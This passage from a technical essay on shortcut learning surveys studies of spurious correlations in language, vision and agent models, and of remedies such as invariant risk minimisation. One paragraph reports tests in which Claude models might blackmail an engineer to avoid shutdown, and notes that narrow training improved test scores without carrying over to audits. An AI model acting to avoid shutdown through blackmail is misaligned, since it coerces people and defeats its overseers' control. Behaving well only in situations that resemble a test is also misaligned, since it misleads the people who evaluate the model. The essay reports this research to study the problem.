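Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small recurrent network without pretraining, using lists of ten numbers as inputs. The shortcut feature was the presence of a 2, which took about 370 bits to transmit for 200,000 examples. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1 (290 bits), counterexamples making up 0.1% of the training data removed all the errors. When the intended feature was that the first number equals the last (about 398,000 bits), the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

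They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it ungrammatical. The intended rule is that the verb must agree with its subject, "teachers". Initially, the noun just before the verb was singular in all the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones, so the models could use that as a shortcut. The version with "wounds" is a counterexample to the shortcut, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical.

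For each of 20 such pairs of features, the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to solve the task almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. When the intended feature was the easier one, the models learned the intended rule without any counterexamples.

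Lovering and colleagues note that this does not establish causation. An experiment could test for it by making one feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. If extractability decides which rule a model learns, pretraining should help with some tasks much sooner than others. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) found that networks' grasp of grammar and meaning levels off with relatively little pretraining data, while commonsense knowledge needs much more and was still improving at the largest amounts tested.

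### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

Real training sets usually contain some exceptions to a shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis takes all its words from the premise but does not follow from it (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*). This is more than the 261 McCoy and colleagues counted, but still less than 0.2% of the data.

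The table shows how models performed after fine-tuning. HANS tests the word-overlap shortcut, and guessing scores 50%. PAWS is a similar test for a different task, in which models decide whether two sentences with mostly the same words have the same meaning. The models in the PAWS column learned that task from a set of question pairs.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
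| BERT-base, random starting weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

To find out where the gains on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The pretrained models had evidently learned from the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, which the network with random starting weights could not do.

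This also helps explain the poor results on PAWS. The paired questions include 247 exceptions to the shortcut, but they are harder to learn from. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and swapping two words can reverse the meaning, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" When the researchers trained models on examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples.

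The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Anyone who ended training when in-distribution accuracy levelled off would have lost most of the benefit.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. That seems too general, since some models in the other two studies chose the intended rule with no counterexamples. But those tasks depended on a single grammatical feature, whereas inference requires a model to combine grammar, word meanings and general knowledge. The intended rule for inference is therefore probably much harder to extract than word overlap.

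### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Pretraining data also contain misleading correlations. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains two networks on pictures and captions from the web. One network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of" followed by each possible name, and picks the closest match. A background that often appears with an animal can help the model match pictures of the animal to its name.

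CLIP models had done very well on altered versions of ImageNet, which suggested that they had largely overcome spurious correlations. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. They built a new test, CounterAnimal, from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. They grouped the photographs of each animal by background and measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each group. If accuracy varied by more than five percentage points, they kept the group with the highest accuracy as "easy" and the group with the lowest as "hard". The test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

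That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Accuracy also dropped for the other models in the next table. They are all vision transformers, with sizes labelled from B (smallest) to bigG (largest). The last model in the table was trained on ImageNet's labels instead of captions.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
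|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Filtered set, 2 billion pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

The ImageNet network had a smaller drop than most of the CLIP models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that web data contain different spurious correlations from ImageNet. But the comparison favours the ImageNet network, because the researchers chose the photographs based on a CLIP model's failures. A test based on an ImageNet network's failures might well reverse the order, as the earlier tests did.

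It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may be harder to recognise against any background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for two strong CLIP models, gaps of about 10 and 6 points remained even with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) adds that high accuracy on the easy photographs does not show that a model used the animal. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models do worse on some natural groups of pictures, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much the models rely on backgrounds.

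### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A language model can associate a topic with the grammatical structure of the sentences about it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

They created such a correlation by fine-tuning three sizes of OLMo 2, a language model, on 21,606 facts, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. Facts about countries, for example, used sentences like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers then tested the models on the same facts written in patterns from other subject areas, such as artistic genres, and in the original pattern with key words replaced by their opposites.

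| Parameters | Original pattern | Pattern from another area | Original pattern, opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The models clearly relied on the sentence pattern and made little use of the words that expressed the relation. They were less accurate with random words in the original pattern, at only 13% to 24%, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result.

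It was partly reasonable for the models to use the pattern. The researchers kept the wording neutral, so a sentence about a person could concern a birthplace or an occupation, and the pattern was the main clue to which. The experiment shows that pretraining on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did not prevent the models from learning this kind of shortcut. It does not show that pretraining created one, because the researchers introduced the correlation in fine-tuning.

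Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in finished models, using templates from a public set of instruction data. They counted a template as "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and as "cross-domain" if it did not, then tested the model on reworded versions of both. On a tweet-sentiment task, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% on the reworded in-domain templates and 48% on the reworded cross-domain ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, although the researchers call this result speculative because they do not know whether GPT-4o trained on that data. The method may exaggerate the drop, because a model that found some templates confusing for any other reason would also do worse on reworded versions of them.

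### A cue that triggers a search

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' idea to this kind of training. In an AI agent, a shortcut can affect the actions the agent takes before answering, as well as the answer itself. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that could search the web or run Python code.

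Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where Python helps. In one run, every factual question but no mathematics question began with "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". This text contained no information about the answer or whether a search was necessary.

For each question, the model generated eight attempts. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the others in their group. Searching often led to correct answers on factual questions, so training made searches more likely. The model could learn to search when the question asked for a fact or when the cue was present, because both rules earned the same reward in training.

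To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues gave the agent mathematics questions with and without the cue and calculated

ΔSearch = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

The questions came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, school-level problems that the agent had not trained on. The table shows results for three cues, each from a separate training run. The third cue was an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags.

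| Cue in training | DeepMath: with / without cue | ΔSearch | GSM8K: with / without cue | ΔSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |

When the agent trained on the same questions without a cue, adding one at test time changed the search rate by less than two points, so the effect came from the pairing in training. An ordinary test could easily have missed this effect because the agent could ignore a useless search and still solve the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index line and 84.4% without it. The answer tags reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

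The reverse experiment produced almost no shortcut. Yang and colleagues put code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the mathematics questions and then tested factual ones. The cues caused few extra Python calls compared with an agent trained without them. The researchers attribute this to the agent's failure to get better at using Python, which left little new behaviour for it to associate with the cues. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. With only two tools and two tasks, though, other differences between searching and coding could also explain the result.

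The meaning of the cue mattered too. Code-like cues paired with factual questions were just as predictive as the web index line had been, but they raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. Pretraining probably explains the difference, since a model trained on a great deal of web text already associates "WEB_INDEX" with searching. That association is sensible in most settings, but here it seems to have made a useless cue easier to adopt.

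Weaker correlations had less effect. With the answer tags, ΔSearch on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, and zero when 70% were. Yang and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the exact threshold may be due to chance.

### Good behaviour that does not carry over

Training on a narrow set of situations can also improve behaviour only in those situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in tests based on fictional dilemmas, in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits. Training Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut its own misbehaviour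 on the tests to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

One could interpret the narrower training as shortcut learning. A rule such as "behave well in stories that look like this test" would fit the training cases and pass the test, much as location did for the stars and moons. Confirming this interpretation would require finding the features that trigger the good behaviour and adding or removing them, as Yang and colleagues did with their cues. Narrow training could also have failed because it covered too few kinds of situation for the model to learn a general principle.

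### What scale changes

Larger models often do better on tests of known shortcuts, including HANS and CounterAnimal. On CounterAnimal, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrank from 20.0 to 10.6 points as networks trained on 2 billion LAION pairs grew. Part of that improvement reflects better recognition in general. The largest network made far fewer errors than the smallest on both groups of photographs, but it made 1.9 times as many errors on hard photographs as on easy ones, compared with 1.7 times for the smallest. By this ratio, the larger network was no less sensitive to the change of background. Wang and colleagues report that larger networks still have an advantage under a different adjustment for overall accuracy.

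More data alone did not help much. Training the same network on five times as many LAION pairs reduced the drop by less than a point, whereas training it on a filtered set of 2 billion pairs reduced it by more than six. The small gain from more LAION pairs would be expected if the extra pictures came from similar sources and contained the same correlations.

Larger models were not much more robust than smaller ones when fine-tuning itself introduced the correlation. The largest OLMo 2 model lost as much accuracy as the smallest when the sentence pattern changed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task with a spurious correlation in 90% of the training data, the larger model scored 31.4% and the smaller 33.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Of two methods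 that learn from judgements of good and bad answers, the larger model scored higher with one (38.2% to 35.8%) and lower with the other (41.6% to 45.0%).

The type of shortcut can also vary with the type of model. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists misleading visual correlations better than simple linear classifiers do, and that larger versions of CLIP resist them even better. But CLIP did much worse than those classifiers when a name was ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or when a picture contained writing. These weaknesses come from matching pictures to text, which classifiers trained only on numbered categories don't do.

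Current evidence suggests that scale weakens some shortcuts but does not eliminate shortcut learning. In the 2026 tests on newly written inference pairs, large language models drew the right conclusions without the familiar cue words but still used the cues when they were present. New abilities also make new shortcuts possible. A model that only classifies sentences cannot start an unnecessary web search, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned a false trigger only for the tool it had learned to use well.

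## Why training data alone cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

Larger networks and more pretraining change which rule a model tends to learn, but when two rules give the same answers on every training example, as the rules for telling stars from moons did, the examples still provide no evidence for one over the other.

Let P be the source of the training data, and let f and g be two rules, such as "classify by shape" and "classify by colour". Suppose that f(x) = g(x) for every input x that P can produce. Then for any n examples from P,

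(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ),

because the two sums match term by term. The equation holds for every loss function and every sample size. It also holds for an in-distribution test, whose examples come from P as well. If one rule has zero error, so does the other, and only the network's inductive bias can decide between them. The textbook Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, draw the same conclusion about cues in general: inputs and labels do not always contain enough information to determine which cue a model should use.

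Real data usually include a few exceptions, which are inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. If exceptions make up a share ε of inputs, the chance that n examples contain none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 1,000, a training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions. A set of 10,000 will contain about ten, but a network can memorise ten examples, and getting every exception wrong lowers a rule's accuracy on an in-distribution test by only a tenth of a percentage point.

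### An experiment with equal cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. They took the idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and then switch to another. Their pictures showed simple objects that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three values of each. In training, the four cues always changed together, so every object of class 1 had the first colour, shape, scale and orientation.

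Four cues with three values each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the training set contained only three of them. The researchers tested the networks on all 81 and calculated accuracy separately for each cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched that cue's value. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues, since every colour appears equally often with every shape, scale and orientation.

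A fully connected network and a vision transformer produced almost exactly this result. A 20-layer convolutional network also relied mainly on colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from different starting weights gave much the same ranking. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale took its place.

To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue by itself. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks therefore preferred cues in order of simplicity, as Valle Pérez and colleagues' work on random parameters would predict.

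The researchers also trained one network to follow colour and another to follow orientation, then found a curve through parameter space that joined the two. The loss on the equal-cue training set stayed close to zero along the whole curve, so a network could switch from one rule to the other without any visible change in training loss. Networks along most of the curve followed the colour rule, which suggests that many more parameter settings produce that rule than the orientation rule.

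This kind of test can detect only the cues that researchers have labelled. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. But none of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on new pictures like those in the training set, so the networks were probably using another cue that nobody had labelled.

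### Underspecification

The networks relied on colour every time in these experiments, perhaps because it was so much simpler than the alternatives. When the possible rules are more evenly matched, small chance differences in training can decide which one a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on an in-distribution test.

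D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well. But by the standard formula for the peak, 30% of the population is infected at the same time with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D at which they started. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using other evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

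The researchers looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more pictures. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

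| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The performance of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's ImageNet accuracy did little to predict how well it would handle the distortions, so a designer could not have used it to pick the more robust copies. Performance varied much less on ObjectNet, though still more than chance errors would explain.

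A test of gender stereotypes comes closer to detecting a shortcut than a test on pixelated pictures, which a model can fail for other reasons. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and measured how strongly the models' gender associations correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although the models' similarity ratings agreed about equally well with human ones (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). In a task that required matching pronouns to nouns, the correlation with the share of women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

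If some copies of a model avoid a shortcut without losing standard accuracy, then a better inductive bias need not lower that accuracy either. D'Amour and colleagues consider this an encouraging part of their results.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest variation appeared on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which word overlap often gives the wrong answer. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

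| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these: phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Of these: passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |

HANS has 1,000 pairs for each type of sentence, so sampling error accounts for only a point or two of these ranges. The original HANS study reported that BERT scored 16% on the pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. That score is fairly typical of BERT, but another seed could have produced 5% or 55%. Comparisons between architectures are therefore weak evidence when they use only one run of each.

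On MNLI, the copies agreed even on individual examples. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all 100 were wrong on another 526, which together make up 72% of the pairs. A designer who saw only those answers could not have known that one copy could tell "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor" much of the time and another never could.

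Some shortcuts did not depend on the random seed. Every copy of BERT failed on passives and did badly on subsequences, so pretraining and the MNLI examples together consistently led to the wrong rule for these sentences. For sentences with swapped subjects and objects, they did not determine which rule a copy learned.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the loss, which probably has many low points that training is equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies that supports this. The copies that used grammar and those that relied on overlap lay in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss. To make the outcome more consistent, McCoy and colleagues suggest models with stronger inductive biases or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.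 They contrast BERT with children, who arrive at similar grammars despite hearing quite different sentences.

### When the shortcut scores higher

Underspecification is the milder of two problems, because the intended rule scores as well as the shortcut on an in-distribution test. In what D'Amour and colleagues call a "structural" failure, the intended rule scores lower than the shortcut. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate rule for that data set has to use the ink, even though a network meant to help with the diagnosis would normally see the skin before anyone had marked it.

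The models of search algorithms that Tanaka and colleagues studied have the same problem. A model given features computed from the ranks of solutions had an R² of 0.66 on both the original problems and the stretched ones. On the stretched problems, it did far better than models that used the scores themselves. But the rank-based features came last on the in-distribution test, so anyone who relied on that test would have chosen a model that did worse on the stretched problems.

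Arjovsky and colleagues designed a set of coloured digits to study this situation, the same task on which Pezeshki and colleagues later tried spectral decoupling. They constructed each picture in four steps:

1. Take a handwritten digit and give it the label 0 if it is between 0 and 4, or 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Reverse the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose a colour that matches the resulting label, red for 1 and green for 0.
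4. Swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

The label errors are introduced before the colouring, so colour follows the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Colour therefore predicts the training labels more accurately than shape does.

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
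|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Using both cues gives no higher training accuracy than using colour alone, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. Colour would still have this advantage with more pictures from the same two environments.

The environments do contain a useful clue, because colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Mixing the pictures together would destroy this clue, since colour would then be right 85% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely shuffle their data in this way. For example, the digits in MNIST came from an older collection in which different groups of people had written under different conditions, and MNIST's makers deliberately spread the writers evenly across the training and test sets.

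Minimising the error in the worst training environment would still favour colour, whose lowest accuracy is 80%, over shape, whose lowest is 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this approach amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors in the training environments. No choice of weights makes shape the better rule for these digits.

### Invariant risk minimisation

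Arjovsky and colleagues proposed instead to look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

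subject to w ∈ argmin over v of Rᵉ(v ∘ Φ), for every training environment e.

The model should predict as well as possible using features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A representation that contains only colour breaks this condition, because the best classifier would give the label indicated by colour a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. If the representation contains only shape, the best classifier gives the label indicated by shape a probability of 75% in both, so the condition is met.

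Solving this problem exactly is very hard, because each environment has a minimisation of its own inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some environment, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, and the training objective penalizes it.

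A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, colour's average reliability, is overconfident in the first training environment and underconfident in the second. Its gradients are about 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A model that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The losses in the two environments add up to 0.85 for the colour model and 1.12 for the shape model. The colour model therefore has the lower penalised loss when the penalty weight λ is small, and the shape model has the lower one once λ is above about 20.

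Arjovsky and colleagues reported the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the standard way relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour alone allows, which suggests that it had memorised some of the exceptions. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower in training but almost 50 points higher in the test, where it came within about six points of a network that had no access to colour.

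Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has no information about which cue people would consider superficial. If shape were the unstable cue and colour the stable one, the same objective would call for a rule based on colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested this reversed version and found that one of IRMv1's failures was clearest there. IRM therefore replaces the designers' idea of the intended rule with a criterion a computer can check, which is stability across the given environments. This criterion matches the designers' idea only if the environments vary in the right respects.

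### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when stability across the training environments guarantees stability elsewhere. In their model, each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to it varies. They assume unlimited data and known environments, so any failure is due to the method itself.

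If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the model is linear, IRM finds the intended rule only when

E > dₑ,

where E is the number of training environments and dₑ is the number of environmental features. With fewer environments, some combination of unstable features will look stable.

Suppose two environmental features each have a variance of 1. For positive examples, they average 2 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 2 in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Their sum averages 3 for positive examples in both environments, so a classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition and is right 98% of the time. In a new environment where the averages are −2 and −1, it is right 2% of the time. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would rule out this classifier, because the sum would average 4 there. No other combination of the two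 features stays the same in all three environments.

Coloured digits have one environmental feature and two environments, so by this count they are an easy case. For images in general, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than environments. They also prove that the deceptive solution has a lower training loss than the intended one, so training with IRM would favour it.

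The result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those of the training environments, and behaves like a model from standard training everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so telling it apart from the intended model could take exponentially many examples. In a sufficiently different environment where the correlations reverse, it is almost always wrong. This proves that such a model exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it, and on coloured digits IRM evidently found something better. Still, the designer faces the original difficulty again, because the two models look equally invariant in every available environment.

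Experiments with coloured digits suggest that the variety of training environments matters at least as much as their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baseline methods did badly on digits with reversed colours after training on environments where colour mostly agreed with the label. Adding an environment where the agreement was somewhat weaker left a large gap between the worst and the typical result. Adding one where colour usually pointed to the wrong label closed most of the gap, but it also put into the training data the change the test was supposed to introduce.

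IRM's advantage can also be small when the shortcut is weaker. In a version of the task from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72.0% out of distribution after training on 500 pictures, compared with 69.0% for standard training and 82.0% for a network that saw only grey digits. Training on 2,000 pictures raised the scores to 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%, far larger gains than switching from standard training to IRM gave.

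### Data without environment labels

Most data sets do not record which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (2022) shows that learning the invariant features is then impossible in general, unless the designer adds more information or assumptions.

Two hypothetical worlds each contain 500 pictures from each of two environments. In world A, shape predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both environments, while colour does so 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In world B, these accuracies are swapped between the two cues. Within each environment, the two cues err independently.

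| Pictures | Both cues right | Only colour right | Only shape right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, environment 1 | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| World A, environment 2 | 280 | 70 | 120 | 30 |
| World B, environment 1 | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| World B, environment 2 | 280 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| Either world, pooled | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 |

Shape is the stable cue in world A and colour is the stable cue in world B, but the pooled data are identical in both. A method given only the pooled data must return the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. Collecting a million pictures would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

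Splitting the pooled data at random doesn't recover the environments, because both halves would have the proportions of the bottom row. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can create new correlations and destroy the stable one the designer was looking for. In the example, putting most of the pictures where only colour is right into one half would make shape look unstable in either world.

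*ZIN* uses additional information about each example, such as the date of a photograph. One part of the system uses this information to sort the examples into groups, choosing the division that makes the current model look as unstable as possible. The other part then trains the model to be stable across those groups. This can work without environment labels, but someone still has to supply information that is suitably related to the environments.

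### Benchmarks on which shortcuts help

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared standard training with methods designed to avoid shortcuts, using out-of-distribution tests on seven data sets with several environments each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to develop IRM, found that carefully conducted standard training did as well as the best of the specialised methods on all seven. If standard training is so prone to shortcuts, the specialised methods should have beaten it.

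They also argue that a method is incomplete if it does not specify how to choose its settings, such as λ in IRM. With coloured digits, choosing λ by accuracy on validation pictures from the training environments would favour a value of zero, because the colour rule scores ten points higher than the shape rule on those pictures. Choosing λ by accuracy in the test environment would avoid this problem, but only by using information the designer is supposed to lack.

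Many out-of-distribution benchmarks show a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy also do best out of distribution. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are flawed because their test sets differ from the training data but do not change the spurious correlations enough to harm models that rely on them.

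Consider a series of models trained on the coloured digits that rely more and more on colour, so that their in-distribution accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. In a test environment where colour is right 80% of the time, their accuracy still rises from 75% to 80%, even though the correlation is weaker. Relying on colour lowers accuracy only when colour is right less than 75% of the time, so a benchmark can reveal this shortcut only if its test data fall below that threshold. When colour is right 10% of the time, the models' ranking is completely reversed.

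The argument shows that success on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts. It doesn't prove that shortcuts are common, because in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy would also rise together if there were no harmful correlations. A designer who knows that deployment will resemble the benchmark can reasonably rely on its results. But as Salaudeen says in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and some critical uses need more protection.

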